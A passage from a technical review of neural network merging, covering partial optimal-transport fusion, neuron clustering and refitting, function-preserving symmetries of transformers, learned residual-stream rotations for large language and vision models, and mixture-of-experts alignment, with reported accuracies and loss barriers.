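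Mathematicians first studied the problem for continuous distributions. *Free boundaries in optimal transport and Monge-Ampère obstacle problems* (Caffarelli and McCann, 2010) gave conditions for a unique solution when the two distributions do not overlap. *The optimal partial transport problem* (Figalli, 2010) extended this to overlapping distributions, provided the plan matches at least as much mass as the two have in common. Below that amount, many plans are optimal because they can match mass without moving it. *Partial Optimal Transport with Applications on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) applied the idea to finite sets of points, in a task where the points left unmatched are unlabelled examples outside the class of interest.

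The partial problem is no harder to solve than the full one, because it reduces to an ordinary transport problem. Each layer gets a dummy neuron of mass α that absorbs unmatched mass at zero transport cost, and the two dummies are forbidden from matching each other.

### From a full merge to an ensemble

Morelli and Eckstein built a merging method on these plans, called Partial OT Fusion, which extends the full matching of Singh and Jaggi. Each hidden layer of the merged network has three groups of neurons: those isolated from A, the merged ones, and those isolated from B. With equal mixing, the weights between two such layers form nine blocks:

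| Into ↓, from → | A's isolated neurons | Merged neurons | B's isolated neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's isolated neurons | A | A | 0 |
| Merged neurons | ½A | ½(A + B) | ½B |
| B's isolated neurons | 0 | B | B |

Here A and B stand for the relevant parts of network A's and network B's weights after alignment. An isolated neuron of A keeps its own weights and applies them to the merged neurons' activations as if they came from A's original neurons. This introduces errors because a merged neuron's activation is a compromise between the two networks. The result is a full merge at α = 0, where only the central block remains, and an ensemble at α = 1, where only the corner blocks A and B remain.

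A transport plan can match part of a neuron's mass and leave the rest unmatched. In practice, Morelli and Eckstein saw this happen to at most one neuron at a time. They split that neuron into two copies, one isolated and one merged, and scaled the copies' incoming weights so that together they function like the original.

If both networks have layers of width n, the merged layer has (1 + α)n neurons. The number of weights grows faster. Leaving out the two zero blocks, a weight matrix between two hidden layers has (1 + 2α − α²)n² entries:

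| α | Neurons, relative to one parent | Weights between hidden layers, relative to one parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.96 |
| 1 (ensemble) | 2 | 2 |

At α = 0.5 the merged network therefore has a quarter fewer neurons than the ensemble but only an eighth fewer of these weights. The whole-network total is somewhat lower, because the input and output layers do not grow. For Morelli and Eckstein's small MNIST networks, setting α = 0.4 increases the parameter count by about 45%.

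Savings in running time are less certain. With α = 0.5 and hidden layers of 16,000 neurons, the merged network took 1.81 times as long to run as a single parent, compared with 2.00 times for the ensemble. At a width of 3,000, merging saved no time.

### Networks trained on different data

The clearest gains came from two ResNet18 networks trained on skewed halves of CIFAR-10. Network A saw 92% of the pictures in five classes and 3% of those in the other five, and B saw the reverse. The remaining 5% of the data was held back for fine-tuning. The parents scored 79.8% and 76.7%. With equal mixing, the merged networks scored:

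| α | Without training (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full merge) | 66.4 | 85.3 |
| 0.2 | 79.2 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 83.4 | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 87.4 | 90.3 |
| 0.6 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.8 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| 1 (ensemble) | 91.3 | 91.8 |

The full merge was worse than both parents. Isolating a fifth of each layer closed about half of the gap to the ensemble, and from α = 0.4 the merged network beat both parents without further training. (An appendix to the same paper gives 77.2% instead of 79.2% at α = 0.2.) The merges also needed no data, because Morelli and Eckstein matched neurons by their weights and estimated the BatchNorm statistics from the angle between matched weight vectors, in place of the correlation that REPAIR measures on real inputs.

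The fine-tuned merges should be compared with fine-tuned parents, because the parents could have used the extra 5% of data too. Network A alone reached 86.8% after the same fine-tuning, so the full merge, at 85.3%, was worse than no merge. The partial merges did better than A from α = 0.2 on. Their extra size does not explain this, because A stayed between 86.4% and 86.8% when Morelli and Eckstein widened it to the same sizes without changing its function and then fine-tuned it.

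In the special-digit test on MNIST, equal mixing limited the full merge to 84.1% and the ensemble to 88.1%. Partial merges scored 86.7% at α = 0.2 and 87.7% at α = 0.6, still below both parents. Partial merging approximates an ensemble, so a bad mixing proportion hurts it too. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data raised the scores to between 95.1% and 96.5%, compared with 94.4% for the better parent fine-tuned the same way.

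On MNIST, revisiting earlier matches helped partial merges as it had helped full ones. The neurons that should stay isolated in one layer depend on the choices in adjacent layers, so Morelli and Eckstein update one layer's plan at a time while holding the others fixed. The plans usually settle after about six rounds. The resulting networks were more accurate than those matched in a single greedy pass or by activations.

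### Networks trained on the same data

Partial merging helps less when both parents learned from the same data. For two VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, 20% more neurons raised the merged accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. Adding the extra neurons unevenly across layers worked better. Morelli and Eckstein kept the second, third and fourth of the eight convolutional layers as a full ensemble and partially merged the others. Those three are among the narrower layers, which are harder to match. The resulting network had 38% more channels than either parent and was more accurate than both.

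Width matters in the same way on MNIST, where pairs of networks with three hidden layers gave these scores:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Parents (%) | α = 0 (%) | α = 0.2 (%) | α = 0.5 (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95.2, 94.9 | 64.7 | 81.1 | 88.8 | 95.8 |
| 100 | 97.0, 97.1 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| 400 | 97.2, 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

Isolation helped the narrowest networks most, while the widest pair barely needed it. Even at α = 0.5, however, the narrowest merged networks performed well below their parents, so either parent would have been a better choice than the merge.

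### Merging neurons within one network

A merge can make room for neurons without a partner by combining neurons that duplicate each other inside the same network, instead of adding width. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023), in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, measure the correlation between the activations of every two neurons in the two layers, whether or not they belong to the same network. They repeatedly average the most correlated pair and remove it from the list, until the original 2n neurons have become n merged ones. The next layer then takes each merged neuron as input in place of both originals. If the method may only pair neurons across networks, it reduces to permuting and averaging.

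The ZipIt experiments used pairs of ResNet20 networks, four times the usual width, each trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. The merged network was tested on all ten. Matching neurons only across networks gave 58.4% accuracy, and also allowing matches within each network gave 79.1%, compared with 87.4% for the ensemble. ZipIt can also leave the last layers separate. Merging only the first 13 of the 20 layers gave 83.8%, using a third more computation than a single network.

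The benefit of matching neurons within a network depends on the network having redundant neurons. On ImageNet, with ResNet50 networks trained on 200 classes each, these matches did not help, and a full merge scored 8.6% with or without them, compared with 63.3% for the ensemble. Merging only the first 10 of 50 layers scored 60.9%, but saved just a tenth of the ensemble's computation. Stoica and colleagues saw the same pattern in narrow CIFAR networks, and suggest that a network near its capacity has few redundant neurons.

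### Refitting the merged weights

Choosing better pairs does not remove the second problem with averaging, which is that each layer's weights no longer suit the inputs they receive. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *PLeaS*, combine partial matching with a correction for this. They find a permutation for each layer, merge the k closest pairs out of d, and keep the rest separate, which gives a layer of 2d − k neurons. They then discard the averaged weights of the merged neurons and solve for new ones. If Z_l holds the average activations of the matched neurons in layer l on a sample of inputs, with one row per input, the new weights W minimise

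‖Z_l W − Z_(l+1)‖².

The merged layer thus learns to turn averaged inputs into averaged outputs. Its weights can be computed in closed form, but Nasery and colleagues use about 100 steps of gradient descent on unlabelled data, so PLeaS as they ran it is not strictly one-shot merging.

They tested it on DomainNet, a collection of clip art, infographics, paintings and photographs in 345 shared classes. The networks were ResNet50s fine-tuned on one style each, starting from different pretrained models. All the merges in this table are the same size as one parent:

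| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.5 |
| Least squares without matching | 12.1 |
| Weight permutation (Git Re-Basin) | 17.8 |
| ZipIt | 25.9 |
| PLeaS | 38.6 |
| Ensemble (twice the size) | 57.4 |

Neither matching nor least squares works well alone, but extra width helps even more than refitting. Averaged over the published results for individual pairs, matching without refitting gives about 16% at the original size and 46% at 1.2 times that size. Refitting raises the second figure to about 52%. Nasery and colleagues estimate how much merging harms each layer by testing configurations on ImageNet, and give more of the extra width to the layers it harms most.

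The matching data need not come from the tasks. Using ImageNet pictures instead of DomainNet ones lowered accuracy by about one point at the original size. For two networks trained independently on ImageNet, PLeaS reached 63.1% accuracy at the original size, compared with 77.5% for a parent, and came within two points of the parents at 1.4 times that size.

*Model Fusion via Retrofitting* clusters neurons instead of pairing them. Luenam and colleagues pool the activations of all the parents' neurons, group them into as many clusters as the merged layer has neurons, and use each cluster's average as a target. They then fit the layer's weights to reproduce the targets. The total error splits exactly into the distance from the original neurons to their targets and the distance from the targets to the merged layer's activations. Unlike PLeaS, the method works upwards through the network and fits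 each layer using the activations that the merged layers below produce, so it can correct earlier errors.

In one test, the parents were VGG networks that classified blood cells. One had learned six types of white cell, and the other had learned the two remaining types. The clustered merge used only 400 pictures of white cells and scored 91.0%, against 88.4% for the ensemble and 57.9% for Git Re-Basin. Git Re-Basin's score varied by about 23 points between runs. The other two scores varied by about three points, so the merge's lead over the ensemble is uncertain. For these networks the fit has a closed form, so the merge involves no gradient training.

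For ResNet50 networks trained on separate sets of 200 ImageNet classes, fitting required gradient descent and much more data. With 1,000 images, the merged network scored 25.1% on all 400 classes, below the 41.1% that each parent scored. With 25,000, it reached 58.9%, compared with 65% for the ensemble. ZipIt scored 37.7% here, but Stoica and colleagues reported 8.6% for a similar test, so results from the two papers are hard to compare directly.

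### Pruning as a kind of merging

Morelli and Eckstein put these methods in one framework by treating the ensemble as a single network of twice the width, which each method then shrinks. Pruning deletes neurons, partial transport merges pairs of neurons from different networks, and clustering merges groups of neurons from either or both networks.

Clustering often beat partial transport on the MNIST networks with different training data, especially near the size of the ensemble. Partial transport did better on the VGG11 pair, where clustering scored 66.3% and pruning 30.7% at the original size, both far below the transport merge. But comparing the methods at equal width gives partial transport an advantage, because it connects the two networks more densely. At α = 0.5, it has 1.75 times as many weights between hidden layers as a parent, compared with at most 1.25 times for pruning.

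The choice of clustering algorithm may explain why papers disagree. On the CIFAR-10 test where their pairing method reached 79%, Stoica and colleagues got only 29.1% with k-means, the standard clustering method. Morelli and Eckstein point out that the usual k-means algorithm suits a few large clusters, whereas merging needs many tiny ones. They got better results by starting with each neuron as its own cluster and joining clusters step by step. Luenam and colleagues use k-means successfully, but they refit the weights afterwards.

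The same operations can compress a single network. *Towards Meta-Pruning via Optimal Transport* (2024) uses a transport plan to fold the less important neurons into the rest. In *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) clustered similar neurons without using any data, and tested this on networks as large as the language model LLaMA-7B. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) describes each neuron by both its incoming and outgoing weights, which helped identify similar neurons in preliminary tests.

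Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Cut Less, Fold More* that folding neurons together reconstructs the original weights more closely than deleting neurons does, if the two compressed layers differ by at most one in rank. In their tests on more than 1,000 trained networks, folding also usually preserved accuracy better, but the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed under certain training settings.

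### How unevenly neurons match

Partial merging works best if some neurons have close counterparts and others have none. Morelli and Eckstein checked this by recording activations on 1,000 inputs and measuring the distance from each neuron to the nearest one in the other network. The distances varied widely within most layers. In the first layer of two VGG11 networks trained on the same data, excluding the most isolated fifth of the channels lowered the average distance from 1.68 to 1.11. In the third layer, it lowered the average only from 4.03 to 3.75.

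They also compared these distances with the distance to the nearest neuron in the same network. In the first layer, a channel's closest match was usually in the other network, at a distance of 1.68 compared with 2.31 within its own. By the last convolutional layer this had reversed, with a distance of 4.27 across networks and 3.62 within the same network. Early channels may therefore have distinct roles that both networks learned, while later layers diverge. The pattern was very weak for fully connected networks on MNIST.

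These measurements come from one pair of networks of each kind, and they do not separate shared neurons from unshared ones. Removing the largest fifth of any varied set of distances lowers its average. The distances also depend on scale, so a neuron that is nearly always inactive will appear close to any other neuron with little activity. Comparing single neurons also misses anything that the other network spreads over several neurons.

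The accuracy gains are ambiguous for a similar reason. Any increase in α moves the merged network towards the ensemble, so some improvement would be likely even if the method isolated the wrong neurons. Isolating the same number of neurons at random would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right ones.

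## Why transformers need more than matched neurons

Every merging method described so far matches neurons. This suits layers with an activation function, where reordering and rescaling neurons are generally the only changes that preserve the network's output. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, also contain long vectors that don't pass through an activation function. Two transformers can hold the same information in these vectors along different axes, so that no coordinate of one corresponds to any coordinate of the other.

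### Changes that leave a transformer's function the same

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds an update to it. Feed-forward layers process each token separately through one set of hidden neurons. Attention layers move information between tokens, using several heads in parallel.

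Let X be a matrix with one row per token. A head of width d_h has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, and computes

softmax( X W_Q (X W_K)^T / √d_h ) X W_V W_O.

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers determine how much each token takes from every other token. The layer adds up the results of its heads.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe the changes that preserve the function of such a network:

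| Part of the network | Change | Compensating change |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | Reorder them | Reorder their outgoing weights |
| Attention heads | Reorder them | None, because the layer adds them up |
| Queries and keys of one head | W_Q becomes W_Q M | W_K becomes W_K (M^(-1))^T |
| Values and outputs of one head | W_V becomes W_V M | W_O becomes M^(-1) W_O |
| Residual stream | Rotate it by G | Every layer that reads the stream undoes G |

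Inside a head, M can be any invertible matrix, so it can rotate, stretch or shear the head's coordinates. It cancels because the attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_K^T, and the head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through W_V W_O. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation comes between W_Q and W_K^T, so fewer choices of M cancel there.

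The residual stream is normalised before it enters each layer. The simplest method, RMSNorm, divides a vector x by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation G doesn't change that number, so RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x) G, and replacing the layer's weights W with G^T W undoes the rotation. In practice, normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation would mix coordinates with different gains, so the gains are first multiplied into the next weight matrix, which doesn't change the function. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, but it becomes RMSNorm if the layers add only vectors with a mean of zero to the stream. All layers must use the same G because they add to the same stream, whereas each head can have its own M.

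### A rotation that no transport plan can undo

Take a residual stream with two coordinates and a copy of the network in which G rotates the stream by 45 degrees. The vector (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and (0, 1) becomes (−0.71, 0.71). On these two tokens, the original coordinates have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the copy's have (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The squared distances between them are:

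| | Copy's coordinate 1 | Copy's coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinate 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Original coordinate 2 | 3.41 | 0.59 |

The best permutation leaves everything in place and has a cost of 0.59, although the two networks compute the same function and undoing the rotation would bring the cost to zero.

Splitting the mass does not help. A transport plan between the two coordinates, scaled so that its rows add up to one, has rows (1 − s, s) and (s, 1 − s), with s between 0 and 1. Undoing the rotation requires the rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), but a plan cannot have negative entries. The same problem arises in any number of dimensions, because a rotation matrix without negative entries must be a permutation. Its rows are at right angles to each other, so no two of them can be nonzero in the same column, which leaves one nonzero entry per column. A soft plan doesn't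 approximate the rotation either. At s = ½, it replaces both coordinates with their average and loses the difference between them.

Averaging the network with its rotated copy weakens the signal. Ignoring normalisation, a signal that one layer writes and another reads passes through ½(I + G) and then ½(I + G^T). In a plane that G rotates by an angle θ, this multiplies the signal by ½(1 + cos θ), which leaves 85% at 45 degrees, half at 90 and nothing at 180, where the copy's coordinates are the negatives of the original's. A rotation in many dimensions turns different planes by different angles, so averaging preserves some parts of the signal while removing others.

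Averaging queries and keys separately causes a similar error inside a head. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two heads that are identical except that the second has its queries multiplied by c and its keys divided by c. The two heads compute the same scores, but the averaged head's scores are too large by a factor of (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4, which is 1.56 for c = 4 and 3.03 for c = 10.

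Such imbalances occur in ordinary training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tracked the relative scale of queries and keys in Pythia, a family of open language models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the two started nearly balanced, but the logarithm of their ratio reached 1.86 in the deeper layers, a factor of about six if the logarithm is natural. In the one-billion-parameter model, it stayed within 0.04. This drift harms a merge only if it differs between the two parents, which these measurements don't cover.

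### The first merges with transport plans

Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*, extended OTFusion to transformers and believed they were the first to merge transformers by aligning their weights. OTFusion hands each layer's plan to the next layer, but in a transformer several plans can arrive at the same point. Imfeld and colleagues therefore needed rules for combining them:

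- Where a layer's output joins the residual stream, they average the plan of the layer and the plan of the stream. Weighting the plans by the size of the activations worked slightly less well.
- The plan from below aligns the inputs of the queries, keys and values. If queries and keys then receive the same permutation, it cancels in the scores, so only the plan for the values needs to continue to the output weights.
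- Heads may not correspond one to one, so they join the coordinates of all heads in a layer and match them together.
- Normalisation gains follow the incoming plan and pass it on unchanged.

The first and third rules can break the exact symmetry even if every plan is a permutation. The average of two different permutations is not a permutation, and moving a query coordinate from one head to another changes the scores of both heads. The realigned parent may therefore lose accuracy before any weights are averaged.

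Imfeld and colleagues trained vision transformers, which classify images, from different random weights on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent without any retraining:

| Method | Two networks | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 92.3 | 91.5–92.3 |
| Plain average | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Hard plans, matched by activations | 24.5 | 43.3 |
| Soft plans, matched by weights | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| Soft plans, matched by activations | 60.9 | 46.6 |

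Imfeld and colleagues computed soft plans with Sinkhorn's algorithm and found that they did much better than hard ones for two networks. Singh and Jaggi had found the opposite for simpler architectures. Imfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the flexibility of soft plans, which they think suits complex components such as attention. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate amount of smoothing. Hard plans were also less stable, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points across random seeds, compared with 0.4 for soft ones.

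Soft plans may have done better for other reasons. In simpler networks, hard plans have the advantage of preserving the parent's function exactly, but the rules above remove much of that advantage in transformers. Imfeld and colleagues also tuned the smoothing for the best merged accuracy, and hard plans have no such setting. With five networks, soft plans were only about three points ahead. No transport plan can undo a general rotation, so soft plans may be limiting the damage from wrong matches without finding the right ones.

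As with earlier architectures, the merged networks beat their parents only after fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Best parent (%) | Ensemble (%) | Plain average, fine-tuned (%) | Transport average, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 64.94 | 68.04 | 64.91 | 65.80 |
| ImageNet | 75.33 | 76.56 | 67.83 | 75.80 |

The parents received no extra training, while the search for the best CIFAR-100 merge included runs of up to 200 epochs, so the leads of less than one point could come from the extra training alone. The eight-point gap between the two fine-tuned averages on ImageNet is stronger evidence that alignment gave a better starting point. The merged networks also reached their best accuracy in as little as a hundredth of the steps used to train the parents. Imfeld and colleagues obtained similar results with the language model BERT, where the merged and fine-tuned network beat both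 parents on a set of language tasks.

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) took more care to use only permutations that preserve the network's function. Their merged language models had consistently lower loss barriers than plain averages, but the barriers did not disappear.

### Rotations inside attention heads

In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced permutations inside each head with rotations. They looked for the rotation R that brings the queries and keys of one head as close as possible to those of the other. Fitting one set of vectors to another by rotation is called a Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. They computed the singular value decomposition U Σ V^T of the sum of the products of the two heads' corresponding weights, and set R = U V^T. A second rotation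 aligns values and outputs in the same way.

On the vision transformers from Imfeld and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of the plain average from 7.6% to 10.2%, which is still no better than guessing among ten classes. It raised the accuracy of a merge with hard transport plans from 32.1% to 32.5%. The gains are probably small because the method compares two heads' weights coordinate by coordinate along the residual stream, where independently trained networks have no shared coordinates. A rotation inside the head cannot correct that mismatch.

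Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model do share those coordinates, but the effect of matching them varied. When Zhang and colleagues averaged DeBERTa language models trained to recognise names, matching raised the score on unfamiliar data from 10.8 to 23.3 out of 100. For RoBERTa, the score was 26.86 without matching and 26.87 with it, presumably because the copies were already aligned.

Maurya and colleagues merge the products W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O, which do not depend on M, so they don't need to search for a rotation. They then split each merged product into two matrices again. A product merged from several heads can have more independent directions than one head has room for, so the split either discards some directions or makes the head wider. The method needs sample inputs but no gradient training. It also depends on a shared residual stream, and Maurya and colleagues use it for models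 fine-tuned from the same starting point.

### One rotation for the whole residual stream

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, aligned the stream itself. They sort the symmetries of a transformer's components into four classes of increasing freedom:

- Permutations apply to feed-forward layers with smooth activation functions such as GELU.
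- Semi-permutations also allow splitting a unit into weighted copies, and apply to ReLU neurons and attention heads.
- Orthogonal maps, meaning rotations and reflections, apply to the residual stream.
- General invertible maps apply inside heads.

Their weight matching extends Git Re-Basin. It solves one Procrustes problem for the whole residual stream, using the weights of every layer that reads from it or writes to it. It then matches heads by comparing their products W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O, and matches feed-forward neurons one to one. Each step depends on the others, so the algorithm repeats them. The barrier kept falling for about five rounds with rotations of the stream, but more rounds brought no significant improvement with permutations.

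Their second method, learned matching, starts from this solution and improves it by gradient descent. At each step it mixes the two networks in a random proportion between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the mixture's loss on training data and adjusts the transformations to lower it. One parent stays fixed, and the other changes only into equivalent versions of itself. The loss barriers were:

| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
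|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the rotation. Both methods train on the task loss, but only the one that can rotate the stream removes the barrier. The networks were small, with six layers and residual streams of 256 coordinates for images and 512 for text.

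Learning changed the weight-matching solution only modestly. The permutations of heads and neurons stayed essentially the same, and most of the corrections to the rotation were smaller than 45 degrees. Learning that started from weight matching brought the barrier to zero within one or two passes through the data, but without that start a barrier remained after 15 passes. The rotation found by weight matching turned different planes by angles spread almost evenly over the full circle. If two networks differed only by such a rotation, averaging them without alignment would keep about half of the signal in the stream and almost erase some directions.

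Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations for heads and feed-forward neurons. These often improved the midpoint network, but the transformed parent no longer computed its original function. The advantage Imfeld and colleagues saw for soft plans may involve the same trade-off.

### Scaling to billions of parameters

Li and Shen applied learned matching to pairs of public vision and language models. The vision models were transformers in small, base and large versions (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L). In each vision pair, one network trained on ImageNet alone, while the other first trained on a larger collection of images. The language models were Pythia models. In each language pair, one trained on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on a version with duplicates removed.

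Li and Shen's two main changes to the method are to learn the invertible maps inside heads as well, and to transform both models instead of fitting one to the other. Transforming both adds no freedom, because if G_A rotates one model's stream and G_B the other's, rotating only the second by G_B G_A^T gives functionally the same path. Li and Shen credit the improvement to easier optimisation. They keep the permutations from weight matching fixed, because learning them changed nothing.

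| Loss barrier for each pair | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching (Theus and colleagues) | Learned matching with maps inside heads | The same, transforming both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| ViT-B | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
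| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Weight matching, the only alignment method here that needs no data, hardly helped. It left the barrier unchanged for ViT-S and raised it for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Bringing the weights of two networks closer together does not guarantee a lower loss between them. Theus and colleagues got far better results from weight matching, but with much smaller networks trained on the same data with the same settings.

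Inside the heads, the maps for values and outputs mattered most. Without them, the barrier rose from 0.82 to 1.17 for ViT-B and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. Leaving out the maps for queries and keys raised the barrier to 0.97 for ViT-B but made no difference for Pythia-160M, possibly because Pythia's rotary position embeddings restrict how queries and keys can be transformed.

Performance along the paths makes these barriers easier to interpret. The next table gives ImageNet accuracy for the vision models and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

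| Pair | The two parents | Midpoint, no alignment | Midpoint, both transformed | Barrier, both transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.4%, 78.7% | 0.1% | 57.1% | 1.11 |
| ViT-L | 85.8%, 83.0% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 0.66 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3, 24.5 | 3,450 | 33.8 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.7, 17.6 | 1,760 | 22.3 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13.2, 13.0 | 558 | 15.7 | 0.18 |
| HF-1.8B | 15.7, 15.0 | 27,900 | 26.7 | 0.55 |
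| OLMo-7B | 10.8, 11.6 | 30,600 | 51.8 | 1.53 |

Alignment turned useless averages into working models, but every merged model in the table was worse than both parents. Even the barrier of 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B means about 20% higher perplexity. The drop in performance was larger on other tasks. The midpoint of the aligned Pythia-1B pair scored 64.4% on science questions, compared with 83.9% for an unmerged Pythia-1B model. The scores were 37.2% and 56.7% on a set of school exam questions, and 56.4% and 71.0% on a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50%.

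OLMo-7B had a much higher barrier than Pythia-6.9B, although they are about the same size and Li and Shen trained their alignments for the same number of steps. Li and Shen suggest that differences in training data, initialisation or the course of training may explain the gap. Different data alone does not necessarily produce such a high barrier, since the parents of HF-1.8B were trained on two different text collections and their barrier was about a third of OLMo-7B's. There is only one pair of models for each case, so the cause remains uncertain.

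### Is a learned alignment still merging without retraining?

Learned matching never retrains the parents, since each computes the same function before and after its transformation. But it is not one-shot merging, because it uses gradient descent on the task loss to improve the network between them.

Alignment takes much less training than pretraining, but the amount is not negligible. For Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Li and Shen ran 50,000 steps, each on 16 sequences of 512 tokens. This comes to about 410 million tokens, compared with about 300 billion for pretraining. Aligning ViTs took the equivalent of five passes through ImageNet. The largest models needed about a day on four GPUs. For Pythia-1B, the rotation of the stream and the maps inside the heads together have at most 19 million adjustable parameters per parent, about 2% of the model's size.

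The Pythia results suggest that this training does more than align the networks. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText and measured perplexity on its test set. After alignment, mixtures of 90% of one Pythia-1B model and 10% of the other had a perplexity of about 13, below the 17.7 of either parent. Without alignment, the same mixtures scored between 23 and 24. The transformations cannot improve the parents, but they can turn the 10% share of the other network into a correction that suits WikiText. A parent fine-tuned on WikiText would probably improve too. The published barrier of 0.23 compares the midpoint with parents that were not fine-tuned on WikiText. The midpoint's loss is 0.54 higher than that of the best point on the path.

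Li and Shen compared their method with other alignments, but not with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Training one parent, or the unaligned average, on the same 410 million tokens would show how much of the result depends on finding a correspondence between the networks. Theus and colleagues partly address this by comparing permutation with rotation of the residual stream. They trained both versions on the same loss, so the better result must come from the rotation, though a rotation also has far more adjustable parameters than a permutation.

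### Mixtures of experts

Many recent language models replace some feed-forward layers with mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to the output for each token. In sparse versions, only the few experts with the highest gate scores run.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes the symmetries of the gate. Reordering the experts together with their gate weights leaves the function unchanged. So does adding the same vector to every expert's gate weights, because this shifts all scores equally and the softmax depends only on their differences. Tran and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases, the gate has no other symmetries if it combines two or more experts. If only the top expert runs, multiplying all gate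 weights by a positive number also leaves the function unchanged. Adding a common vector to one model's gate doesn't affect the loss barrier, so only the order of the experts matters for merging.

Each expert also has its own hidden neurons, so aligning experts takes two stages. The first matches experts by comparing either their internal weights or their gate weights minus the average over all experts. Internal weights must be compared in a form that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. If the matrix A holds an expert's incoming weights, with one row per neuron, A^T A is such a form, since reordering the rows of A leaves it unchanged. The second stage matches neurons within each pair of matched experts, using Git Re-Basin's weight matching.

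With four experts there are 24 possible orders, so Tran and colleagues could test them all. In vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the order chosen by either method ranked between second and fifth on average. Its barrier exceeded that of the best order by at most 3.4% of the difference between no alignment and the best alignment. A poor order of experts could be nearly as bad as no alignment, even when the neurons inside each expert were matched. Tran and colleagues found low-loss straight paths for dense gates, for sparse gates with two active experts, and for a design by the company DeepSeek in which one expert is always active. Their tests included image classifiers and GPT-2 models, with up to 16 experts per layer.

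Permutations were enough here because the networks shared almost everything else. Tran and colleagues took a trained transformer, replaced the feed-forward network in one or more layers with a randomly initialised mixture of experts, and trained only the new parts, using a different random seed for each copy. The copies therefore had the same attention heads and residual stream coordinates. Two mixture-of-experts models trained separately from the start would also differ in those coordinates, and reordering experts cannot undo a rotation of the residual stream.

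## Matching networks with different numbers of layers

Every merge described so far pairs each layer of one network with the layer at the same position in the other. Networks of different depths cannot be fully paired this way, so merging them requires finding which layers correspond as well as which neurons do.

### Keeping the layers in order

*On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) extended OTFusion to networks of different depths. The method matches each hidden layer of the shallower network to a different hidden layer of the deeper one, keeping the layers in order. It always pairs the networks' first hidden layers with each other and their last hidden layers with each other, and chooses the remaining pairs to minimise the total cost.

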